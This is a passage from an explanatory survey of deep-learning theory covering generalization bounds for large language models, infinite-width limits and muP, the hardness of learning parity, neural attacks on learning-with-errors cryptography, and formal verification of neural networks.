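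The analyst first fixes a probability distribution P over weights without looking at the data. After training, the analyst chooses a second distribution Q around the trained weights and considers a noisy network that draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction. Up to small terms, the noisy network's error on new examples is at most its training error plus √(KL / 2m), where m is the number of training examples and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q differs from P. If the network can tolerate a lot of noise in its weights without making more mistakes, Q can be broad and KL is small.

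Dziugaite and Roy trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images, then searched for the Q that gave the best bound. For a network with about 471,000 weights, KL was 5,144 and the noisy network's training error was 2.8%. The formula gives a limit of about 24%, and the sharper version they used gives 16.1%, while the measured test error was 3.4%. Their upper estimate of the same network's VC dimension was 26 million. When they trained it on random labels, KL rose to 201,131 and the bound correctly became vacuous.

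The bound avoids the problem that Nagarajan and Kolter found because it applies to the noisy network. They showed that PAC-Bayes bounds for the original networks in their examples would be nearly vacuous too. They conjecture that noise or compression removes tiny quirks of a trained network that ruin a uniform bound but rarely affect the network's answers.

For language models, theorists have mostly used compression. If a trained model compresses to B bits, a version of the same theorem limits the gap to about √(B · ln 2 / 2m) times the range of the loss. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the first informative bounds of this kind in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), but to make the models compressible enough, they had to restrict training so severely that the models wrote ungrammatical text.

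In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues extended the method to models that people used. They counted tokens instead of documents as the data points, which raised m to 1.2 trillion, and compressed Meta's LLaMA2 models by rounding each weight to about two bits. The bound on the rate of wrong next-token guesses was 47.5% for the model with 7 billion weights and 58.3% for the one with 70 billion.

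At two bits per weight, the formula's compression term is about 6 points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger. That leaves errors of roughly 41% and 38% on the text itself, which are the estimates in the last two rows below.

| Network | Bound on error | Measured error | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 471,000 weights | 16.1% | 3.4% | 50% |
| MNIST, 2.4 million weights | 22.3% | 3.5% | 50% |
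| MNIST, random labels | vacuous | 50.3% | 50% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 47.5% | about 41% | 99.99% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 58.3% | about 38% | 99.99% |

The bounds for LLaMA2 are much closer to the measured error than the early ones for MNIST, but they rank the models in the wrong order. They also don't apply to new contexts. Because successive tokens aren't independent, the theorem covers only fresh draws of the next token after contexts already in the data.

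Larger models generalize better, and later bounds have begun to reflect this. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) considers models trained on the number of tokens per weight that makes the best use of a given amount of computation, usually about 20. As these models grow, their size in bits per training token stays roughly constant, while two other parts of the bound shrink: the variance of the loss and the loss added by rounding the weights.

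In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found a much shorter description of what a model has learned. A "student" model generates candidate training texts, and a "teacher" model, which trains on real data, picks the ones the student should learn from. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the list of picks can rebuild the trained student. A pick takes few bits when the two models already make similar predictions, so the length of the list depends on how much the student has learned, not on how many weights it has. For compute-optimal language models, the list took about one bit per weight, compared with four for the best earlier method.

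That makes a large difference to the guarantee. With 20 tokens per weight, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the variance term left out, the formula that Qiu and colleagues use gives a maximum gap of about 2.9 bits per token at four bits per weight and 0.9 at one. Random guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token. In their experiments, the number of bits per weight fell as models grew, so the bound improved with scale. If the trend continues, the maximum gap will eventually shrink to zero. However, the guarantee applies to the student, and computing it requires running a special training process from the start.

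Other theorists have applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses only the change this training makes to an existing model's weights.

All these bounds still predict a network's error less accurately than simply testing it. Dziugaite and Roy point out that testing on 10,000 held-out images guaranteed an error of at most around 3% for networks whose PAC-Bayes bounds were 16% to 22%. The bounds are more useful as explanations, because they show that trained networks contain far less information than their size suggests. They assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples, so they don't cover unfamiliar or deliberately chosen inputs.

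### Infinite width and the neural tangent kernel

Adding weights does not necessarily make a network's behavior more complicated. As a layer gets wider, random differences between its units average out, and under suitable conditions the network approaches a definite limit. Theorists hoped to understand large networks by studying that limit, as physicists describe a gas without following each molecule.

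In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler worked out one such limit. In a network with one hidden layer of n units, the output is the sum of the units' signals, multiplied by random weights and divided by √n. The n random terms largely cancel and add up to about √n, so the division keeps the initial output about the same size at any width. A step of gradient descent then changes each unit's signal by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Those changes all push the output in the same direction, so n of them, each divided by √n, change it by an amount that doesn't shrink as n grows. The network can therefore learn while its units barely change. With 10,000 units, each signal shifts by about 1%, and in the limit it doesn't shift at all.

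For two inputs x and x′, the neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at x and at x′. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. K changes during training in a finite network but stays fixed in an infinitely wide one. In the infinite network, the output on x changes at a rate of exactly −Σ K(x, x_i) · (f(x_i) − y_i), where the sum runs over the training examples x_i, f(x_i) is the current output and y_i is the correct one. This equation is linear and can be solved. As Nagarajan and Kolter note, the network is then a linear model applied to a large set of random features that don't depend on the data.

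The kernel led to proofs that gradient descent can fit the training data perfectly if the network is wide enough, but the required widths were far larger than those of any real network. A well-known early theorem by Simon Du and colleagues requires a width that grows like the sixth power of the number of examples, which comes to more than 10^28 units for CIFAR-10.

A fixed kernel also can't describe feature learning, in which hidden units come to respond to useful patterns such as edges, faces or parts of speech. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues computed the exact kernel for infinitely wide convolutional networks, the usual type for images. This kernel reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a record for a pure kernel method but about 6 points below a comparable finite network and well below the best networks of the time. The failure is even clearer for language. Greg Yang and Edward Hu pointed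 out in 2020 that, in this limit, a model that learns a list of numbers for each word would keep its random starting numbers, so "king" would end up no closer to "queen" than to "cabbage". Pretraining a model on one task to learn features for another would also be pointless.

### Maximal update parametrization

The limit has no feature learning because of how it scales the network, and a different scaling gives a different limit. Suppose we divide the output by n instead of √n and increase the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, in proportion to n. Each unit's signal then changes by about the same amount however wide the network gets, so the units keep learning. The output adds up n of these changes and divides by n, so it also changes by about the same amount at any width.

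Yang and Hu extended this reasoning to deep networks. Their maximal update parametrization, or muP, is a set of rules for how initial weights and learning rates should depend on width. It is called maximal because it lets every layer change as much as it can without the network's signals growing without bound as width increases. Engineers usually train language models with Adam, a form of gradient descent that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. In a network of width n, a unit in a hidden layer receives n signals. The effects of changing its n weights tend to add up, so its total input shifts by about n times the learning rate. muP therefore makes the learning rate for these weights proportional to 1/n.

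If these rules make networks of different widths train in nearly the same way, the best settings should also be nearly the same. This is useful because engineers can try hundreds of settings on a small model, which would be too expensive on a large one. With the usual parametrization, the best learning rate changes as the model gets wider, and a rate that suits the small model can make training diverge on the large one.

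In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, tested the prediction in *Tensor Programs V* on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They made a small copy by reducing the width to 256, which left about 40 million weights. They tried random settings on the small model and used the best ones in the large model, where muP's rules divide the hidden layers' learning rate by 16. The large model did better than the published GPT-3 of the same size and about as well as the published model with 13 billion weights. The search took 7% as much compute as training the large model once. Part of the gain may have come from the new model's different method of encoding word positions. But in the same paper, BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, also beat its published results when trained with settings found on a 13-million-weight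 model.

The original muP theory lets only the width grow. In 2025 Nolan Dey and colleagues proposed CompleteP, a set of rules that also transfers settings to deeper transformers, and reported that it needed 12% to 34% less computation than earlier parametrizations. The same year, Soufiane Hayou proved that in deep linear networks the best learning rate approaches a nonzero constant as width grows under muP, but not under the standard or neural tangent parametrization.

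Other experiments suggest that muP isn't the only way to get this benefit and that its theory may not fully explain it. In 2024 Katie Everett and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion weights. They found that settings could carry over under every parametrization they tried, given the right learning rate for each layer. One rule for setting these learning rates made the usual parametrization perform better than muP. In 2025 Atli Kosson and colleagues found that muP's assumption about how weight changes line up with a layer's inputs holds only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, weight decay is mainly what keeps training consistent across widths.

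### Why one limit forecast better

The neural tangent and muP limits are both mathematically sound, and both describe networks of infinite width. The neural tangent limit misled people because its scaling removes feature learning, whereas networks of practical width still learn features. Yang and Hu showed that feature learning also fades under the usual parametrization as width grows, if the learning rate is low enough to keep training stable. For muP, they chose the scaling to preserve the behavior they wanted. Engineers could then build their networks to follow muP's rules, which made the theory's assumptions more nearly true of those networks.

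The tangent kernel was also the more ambitious forecast. It was supposed to predict the function that a network learns, so any missing ingredient would show up as an error. Transferring settings from a model of width 256 to one of width 4,096 requires only that the two respond to the learning rate in a similar way, and engineers can use this without solving the equations of the limit. Before training the large model, they can check for transfer with little compute by training models at several small widths and seeing whether the best learning rate stays the same. Kosson and colleagues' findings are a reason to keep checking, because the transfer seems to depend partly on details of training that the limit leaves out.

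## Parity and other functions that gradient descent cannot learn quickly, 1989 to 2026

Early theorists of training were mostly too pessimistic, but some identified particular functions that gradient descent can't learn in a reasonable time, and experiments have largely confirmed those predictions. The best-known example is parity, which Rosenblatt's perceptron couldn't express. A modern network can express it easily, but gradient descent has trouble finding the right weights.

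### Learning as codebreaking

In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt the result. An eavesdropper can therefore produce any number of encrypted messages paired with their originals, and an algorithm that could learn decryption from them would break the cipher. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1989) used this idea to prove that even some simple functions are hard to learn.

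One example uses the RSA cipher, which encrypts a number x as r = x^e mod N, the remainder when x^e is divided by N. N and e are public, but N is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can work out a secret exponent d such that r^d mod N = x. In the learning problem, each input contains N, e and the list r, r², r⁴, r⁸ and so on, all mod N, and the label is the last bit of x. Given this list, decryption only requires multiplying the powers that correspond to the 1s in the binary form of d, which a network of threshold units with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can do. But cryptographers had already proved that anyone who can predict the last bit slightly more often than chance can recover all of x. A learner that did slightly better than guessing would therefore break RSA, whatever kind of predictor it produced.

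For a 2,048-bit RSA key, each input in Kearns and Valiant's construction has about 4.2 million bits. Nobody is known to have trained a network to decrypt RSA in this way. But the theorem is conditional and concerns a function that cryptographers designed to resist prediction.

### The statistical query bound

Theorists can prove a lower bound for learning parity without relying on an unproved conjecture, as long as they restrict how the learner uses its data. Each input consists of n random bits, and the label is the parity (odd or even) of the number of 1s in k hidden positions. The learner has to find those positions.

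Kearns later introduced the statistical query model, in which the learner chooses a function q(x, y) of an input x and its label y, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of q over all examples to within a tolerance τ. The learner never sees individual examples. Gradient descent is similar, because each batch of examples gives only a noisy estimate of the average gradient.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) outlines the lower bound, which follows from the fact that any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. If we write labels as +1 and −1, the average product of two different parities is zero, so they behave like perpendicular vectors. Any query can be written as a(x) + y·b(x). The average of a(x) does not depend on the hidden positions, so a query can reveal them only through the average of y·b(x), which is the correlation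 between b and the hidden parity. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of b's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ. For all the others, the average of a(x) is an acceptable answer, so a query that gets this answer rules out at most 1/τ² candidates.

The number of candidates is the number of ways to choose k positions from n, which grows like n^k for fixed k. If the learner makes T queries, T/τ² must be at least about as large as the number of candidates. Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² random examples, so T/τ² is also roughly the number of examples the learner has to process.

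For n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 triples. With a tolerance of 0.1, each query rules out at most 100 of them, so the learner needs about 196 queries. Answering each query takes about 100 examples, or about 19,600 in total. With a tolerance of 0.01, two queries might be enough, but each takes about 10,000 examples, so the total is still about 20,000.

Twenty examples are enough to identify the hidden triple with 98% probability, because a wrong triple agrees with each label only half the time. A learner that can look at individual examples can also treat them as linear equations modulo 2 and solve them by Gaussian elimination in roughly 50³ = 125,000 steps. This is just as fast for 25 hidden positions, when there are about 1.3 × 10^14 candidates. The bound therefore applies to learners that use noisy averages, not to every algorithm. But elimination fails if some labels are wrong, and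 theorists believe that for any algorithm, finding sparse parities from noisy labels takes a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k.

### Why the gradient carries almost no signal

If the hidden set can have any size, there are 2^d possible parities of d bits. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) bounded how much the gradient depends on which parity produced the labels. At any fixed setting of the weights, the gradient's average squared distance from its mean, taken over all the parities, is at most G²/2^d, where G² is a limit on the average squared size of the gradient of the network's output. The bound is this small again because the parities are perpendicular functions, which have to share a fixed total of squared correlation.

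With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden set is typically at most G/32,768 in size. Random variation in a batch of B examples can be about G/√B, which may exceed that signal unless the batch contains around a billion examples. Each additional bit doubles that batch size. A wider or deeper network doesn't help unless it increases G enormously.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested whether gradient descent could learn parities of d bits, using a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, which is enough to express every such parity. The network learned more slowly as d increased, and at around 30 bits it did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. Theory and experiment therefore agreed at input sizes far below those of ordinary machine learning problems.

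The argument for this result requires the parity to be over an unknown, randomly chosen subset of the bits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn the parity of all the bits. People sometimes overstate the result, as when *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) summarizes it as showing that no network trained by gradient-based methods can model parity on moderately long strings.

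### Sparse parities and hidden progress

When only a few positions are hidden, the lower bound is small enough to compare with successful training. Barak and colleagues tried two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 ReLU or polynomial units, single neurons with zigzag or sine-wave activations, and a "PolyNet" that multiplies k weighted sums together. They also tested simple transformers. The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 bits, with two, three or four hidden positions. They used batch sizes from 1 to 1,024 and several loss functions and types of starting weights. Every main configuration reached 100% accuracy in at least a fifth of its runs with one of four learning rates. The transformers succeeded only with batches of 16 or more.

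Training took at most 100,000 steps. On small problems, the number of steps grew like n^(αk), where n is the number of input bits, k is the number of bits that matter, and α is a small constant that depended on the architecture. Training time depended on k much as the statistical query bound suggests, even though the networks had no built-in information that only a few bits mattered. The exponent increased for larger n, so the number of steps rose further above the theoretical minimum. The bound correctly predicted that the task would get harder quickly, but it underestimated the difficulty for larger n.

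In most runs, including many with 50 bits and three hidden positions, the loss barely changed for a long time and then suddenly fell. Training did not seem to be a random search during the flat period, because some random searches would have succeeded early, and none of a million runs finished much earlier than usual. The timing also depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which examples the network saw. While the loss was flat, the largest change in any weight since the start of training kept growing.

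A single ReLU neuron with 51 inputs, all with a starting weight of 1, shows how gradient descent can find the hidden bits of a parity. The bits are written as +1 and −1, and the label is the product of the bits in four hidden positions. With a simple loss, the gradient for input i is, apart from its sign, the average of the label times x_i over the examples that activate the neuron. If i is hidden, multiplying by x_i cancels it from the label and leaves a parity of three bits; otherwise it leaves a parity of five. The neuron is active when most of the bits are +1, which correlates more strongly with small parities than with large ones. The exact formula gives gradient magnitudes of about 0.00115 for the hidden inputs and 0.00007 for the others. A batch of roughly ten million examples would be enough to tell them apart, which is close to n^k (51^4, or 6.8 million). With smaller batches, training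 adds up the same weak signal over many steps.

A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a network is learning nothing. But progress that doesn't show in the loss doesn't make large parity problems feasible. If the parity depends on ten unknown positions among 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of positions, more than a billion times the number of tokens in a large language model's training data.

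### Ways around the bound

The bound assumes noisy gradients, uniformly random inputs and labels that give only the final answer. Researchers have made parity learnable by removing each of these assumptions.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, showed that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities if its gradients are precise enough. They designed networks whose structure and starting weights make stochastic gradient descent carry out the steps of any chosen efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, which learns parities. This works because each update uses a precise gradient from an individual example instead of a noisy average, and with enough noise the lower bound applies again. The construction has little practical value because the designer must already know an algorithm that solves the problem.

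Changing the inputs is more practical. If an input contains a single 1, its label shows whether that position is in the hidden set. A curriculum can start with such sparse inputs and introduce denser ones later. Amit Daniely and Eran Malach proved in 2020 that networks can learn sparse parities efficiently from a different nonuniform distribution, in which the hidden bits in each input are all equal. Curricula also help with modular addition, in which a total returns to zero whenever it reaches a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which networks learned modular addition of many integers after researchers included sparser examples and added a penalty term to the loss.

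The learner can also receive labels for intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to look at k small pictures of lines and compute the parity of the number that sloped upward. When they trained a network only on the final answer, learning slowed sharply as k grew, until the network made no progress in 20,000 steps. Networks that also received a label for each picture did much better after 2,500 steps.

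Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved a similar result for chain of thought in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. Their one-layer transformer computes a parity through a series of smaller parities. If training supplies the correct intermediate results, the model can learn the task in a single gradient update. There are about 537 million ways to choose eight hidden bits from 50, but a chain of seven two-bit parities requires only seven choices of a pair, each from at most 1,540 pairs. Normally someone has to know the hidden set to supply the intermediate results, although Kim and Suzuki also proved that a model can learn efficiently from its own generated steps if it has extra data for checking them.

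### Neural attacks on learning with errors

Cryptographers base some ciphers on learning with errors (LWE), a problem closely related to noisy parity. The secret s is a list of n integers modulo q. An attacker sees random lists a together with b = a·s + error mod q, where a·s multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If q is 17, a is (3, 14, 5, 9) and s is (0, 1, 0, 1), then a·s is 23, which is 6 modulo 17, and an error of 1 makes b equal 7. With q = 2, the problem is parity with some wrong labels. For larger q, b is still a periodic function of a weighted sum. Shamir proved in 2016 that gradients carry very little signal about such functions too, if the inputs have a smooth distribution.

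LWE is the basis of Kyber, which the US government standardized as ML-KEM to protect data against future quantum computers. Starting in 2022, a group that included researchers at Meta tested whether transformers could find the secret s. *SALSA* (Wenger, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer to predict b from a. A transformer that does better than chance must have learned something about s, which the attacker can extract with chosen inputs. For a secret of 0s and 1s, adding q/2 to one entry of a changes b by about q/2 if the matching secret entry is 1, and hardly at all if it is 0.

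The original attack reached dimension n = 128 but found only secrets with at most three nonzero entries. There are 341,376 ways to choose three positions from 128, few enough that exhaustive search would have worked too. Later versions first used lattice reduction, a standard codebreaking technique, to combine samples in a way that makes many entries of a smaller. The sum a·s then wraps around the modulus less often, so the function is easier for the network to learn. Like a curriculum, this avoids the theoretical obstacle by changing the input distribution.

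| Attack | Dimension n | Bits in modulus q | Most nonzero entries recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICANTE, 2023 | 256 | 23 | 31 |
| VERDE, 2023 | 512 | 41 | 63 |
| Saxena and colleagues, 2025 | 512 | 12 | 7 |
| Saxena and colleagues, 2025 | 1,024 | 26 | 6 |
| Alfarano and colleagues, 2026 | 256 | 12 | 14 |
| Alfarano and colleagues, 2026 | 512 | 28 | 12 |
| Alfarano and colleagues, 2026 | 512 | 41 | 75 |

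The two 2025 figures in the table come from *TAPAS* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025), which provides data sets and baseline results for other researchers. Both are for Cool and Cruel, a rival attack that uses brute-force search and linear regression instead of a transformer. The transformer recovered at most six and five nonzero entries, respectively, in the same settings.

ML-KEM has a total dimension of 512, 768 or 1,024, so these attacks have reached deployed dimensions. But its modulus has only 12 bits, and its secrets are dense. In the version with dimension 512, each secret entry is an integer from −3 to 3 and nonzero about 69% of the time, so a typical secret has about 352 nonzero entries. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) used Kyber's settings and recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries in 28 to 36 hours. The chance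 that a real Kyber key is that sparse is less than one in 10^230.

Lattice reduction is less effective when the modulus is smaller. In the *TAPAS* data with dimension 512 and a 12-bit modulus, reduction left 411 of the 512 columns essentially unreduced. A typical ML-KEM secret would have about 280 nonzero entries in those columns. Alfarano and colleagues' improved attack can handle at most eight, up from three for earlier neural attacks.

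Even in the most favorable settings, lattice reduction narrows the search far more than the transformer does. When Alfarano and colleagues recovered a secret with 75 nonzero entries in dimension 512, a direct search would have needed about 10^91 attempts. But reduction had left only 46 columns unreduced, with seven nonzero entries among them, which can be placed in about 54 million ways. After each round of training, the transformer's output gave 15,000 guesses to try, a real improvement on blind search of the remaining possibilities.

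Alfarano and colleagues also trained networks on unreduced data with n = 64. With each example repeated 20 times, the smallest noisy data set that worked had 4 million examples for secrets with four nonzero entries, 20 million for five and 50 million for six. The amount of data needed rose quickly, but more slowly than the number of possible positions for the nonzero entries, which grows about tenfold with each added entry. Without repetition, most of the secrets with five or six nonzero entries could not be recovered. The simple form of the statistical query argument assumes fresh examples for each estimate, so it doesn't fully describe this kind of training.

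These attacks are more relevant to homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. *The cool and the cruel* (Nolte, Malhou and colleagues, 2024) notes that homomorphic encryption software routinely uses sparse secrets for efficiency. Designers who want a safety margin can use denser secrets.

AI has since attacked lattice problems through mathematics rather than by training on LWE samples, so the limits on gradient descent didn't apply. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm found by a research version of its model Claude. *KI und Kryptografie* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the algorithm solves certain structured lattice problems, including variants of LWE, in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial but far less than exponential. The result is asymptotic, and ML-KEM remains unbroken. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’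 discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), the attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

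## Verifying neural networks, 2017 to 2026

A network that does well on every test may still behave badly on an untested input. Verifying a network means proving that no input in a given region produces a forbidden output. For example, the region might contain every image that differs from a certain photograph of a stop sign by at most 1% in each pixel, and the forbidden outputs might be every label except "stop sign". Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the region that produces a forbidden output. In 2017 researchers published a proof that this problem is NP-complete, and in the same paper they solved it for networks designed for use on aircraft.

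### Reducing satisfiability to verification

For any input to a trained network, each ReLU is either on (positive) or off (zero). If we know which units are on, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly determine whether any input with that pattern gives a forbidden output. But N units have 2^N conceivable patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a reduction from 3-SAT in *Reluplex* to argue that finding an input that gives a forbidden output is NP-complete.

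Each variable of the formula becomes an input x, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a negated variable becomes 1 − x. For each clause, a ReLU computes max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's three terms. The result is 0 if at least one term is true and 1 if all three are false. Subtracting each result from 1 and adding the differences gives the number of satisfied clauses. If the network's output is forbidden from equaling the total number of clauses, a counterexample is an assignment that satisfies the formula.

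The network must also rule out fractional inputs, because setting every input to ½ would make every clause count as satisfied. Katz and colleagues added units for this purpose, but the units as published still allow ½. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired the proof in 2021. One function that works is x − max(0, 2x − 1), which rises from 0 to ½ as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Requiring this function to equal 0 leaves only x = 0 and x = 1.

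### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Given the theorem, Katz and colleagues expected poor performance in the worst case but reasonable performance in practice, as with SAT solvers. Their algorithm, Reluplex, extends the simplex method. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and at first ignores the rule that connects them. Simplex steps bring all variables within their limits. Reluplex then repairs pairs that break the ReLU rule. A repair may push other variables outside their limits, so the process repeats. If a pair needs five repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. It also keeps tightening the limits on each variable, which can avoid a split by showing that a ReLU's input is always positive and the ReLU must therefore be on.

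"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" (2017) tested the Reluplex algorithm on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible actions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One property to verify was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, in an average of 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. For a different property, it found an input on which one network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table the network was meant to replace.

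A network with 300 units has 2^300, or about 10^90, conceivable on-off patterns. Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network for the first property. The maximum depth of nested splits averaged 47 across the tested networks for that property and at most 69 for any other. After Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, the tightened limits often determined whether each remaining unit was on or off.

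The 10^90 figure exaggerates the achievement, though. Because the network has only five inputs, the 50 units in each layer can divide any region where the earlier layers are linear into at most 2.4 million pieces. At most about 10^38 patterns can therefore occur across the six layers, which is still far too many to check one by one.

Verification time depended heavily on the size of the region. At one test point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 in each input left the advice the same. For changes of up to 0.1, it took 14,560 seconds.

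### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Most leading verifiers now compute bounds on the output directly from bounds on the input, and split the problem only when those bounds are too loose.

A small example network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, A = max(0, x) and B = max(0, 2x − 1). Its output, A − B, must not exceed 0.6. The verifier has to prove that the network is safe, which is true because the largest possible output is 0.5, at x = 0.5.

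The simplest method, interval propagation, tracks only the smallest and largest values of each quantity. A lies between 0 and 1. The sum 2x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so B also lies between 0 and 1. The method therefore shows only that A − B is at most 1, which doesn't prove safety. This bound is loose because it combines the largest A with the smallest B, even though both reach their maximum at x = 1.

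Linear bound propagation avoids some of this loss by keeping track of x. On this range, A is never above the line (x + 1)/2. B is never below (2x − 1)/4, because a line through the bend of a ReLU with a slope between 0 and 1 never rises above the ReLU. Subtracting gives A − B ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1)/4. The x terms cancel, leaving 0.75, which is better but still above 0.6.

Now the verifier branches on whether A is on. If A is off, x is at most 0, so B is off too and the output is 0. If A is on, it equals x, and B is at least (2x − 1)/2, so the output is at most x − (2x − 1)/2 = 0.5. Both cases are safe, which completes the proof. If outputs above 0.4 were forbidden instead, no proof would exist, and the verifier would eventually find a counterexample such as x = 0.5.

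In this example, no method that approximates each unit separately with straight lines can get below 0.75 without branching. Hadi Salman and colleagues studied this limitation in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). A convex relaxation replaces the bent graph of a ReLU with a simpler region that contains it, which lets the verifier solve the problem efficiently. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years of computation to find the best bounds that any relaxation of this kind could give for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. These were not much better than the bounds from existing fast methods, and a large gap remained between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. Better software for the same relaxation therefore wouldn't have helped much. The barrier applies only to this class of methods, and verifiers can get past it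 by branching or by adding constraints that link several units.

### What the annual competition shows

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020 and now runs all the tools on equal-cost hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams took part, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and uses gradient ascent to choose slopes like the ¼ and ½ above.

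| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Queries solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks is now routine. Three tools solved all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. One of them, PyRAT, used a GPU and took one to three seconds per network to prove the property that had taken Reluplex 2.7 hours per network.

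The 3-SAT networks encode random formulas of up to 100 variables, using much the same construction as the NP-completeness proof. Four tools solved all of them, so even networks built this way aren't necessarily hard to verify at the sizes in the competition. Formulas this small are also easy for ordinary SAT solvers, so the result doesn't show that the worst case is harmless.

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, but some of its queries allow changes to only a single pixel. The transformer queries allow every pixel to change by one brightness level out of 255, and the benchmark's designers had removed the easy cases. Attention also multiplies changing quantities together and applies exponentials to them. Branching on a ReLU makes it linear, whereas splitting the range of a product or an exponential only makes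 the approximation tighter. (Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. But this benchmark can't reliably expose a tool that wrongly reports safety, and ACT received penalties for ten answers on other networks.)

Engineers can make verification easier by training for it, but this makes the networks less accurate. A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist changes of 2 brightness levels classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0%. For changes of 8 levels, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on the same images. Even for networks trained this way, about 5% of 60,000 queries were unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

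Verifiers can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties for wrong or unsupported answers, and α,β-CROWN received one. Ladner and colleagues therefore want future tools to output proofs that another program can check.

### Randomized smoothing

In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave certificates for much larger image classifiers by a method that doesn't analyze the weights. Randomized smoothing runs the classifier on many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and outputs the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p. Cohen and colleagues proved that changing the image by a Euclidean distance of less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can't alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, that distance is about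 0.5. In practice, the method estimates p from perhaps 100,000 runs, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

At that length, with brightness running from 0 to 1, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a separate image-generating network to remove the noise before classification. The two networks together had about 860 million weights.

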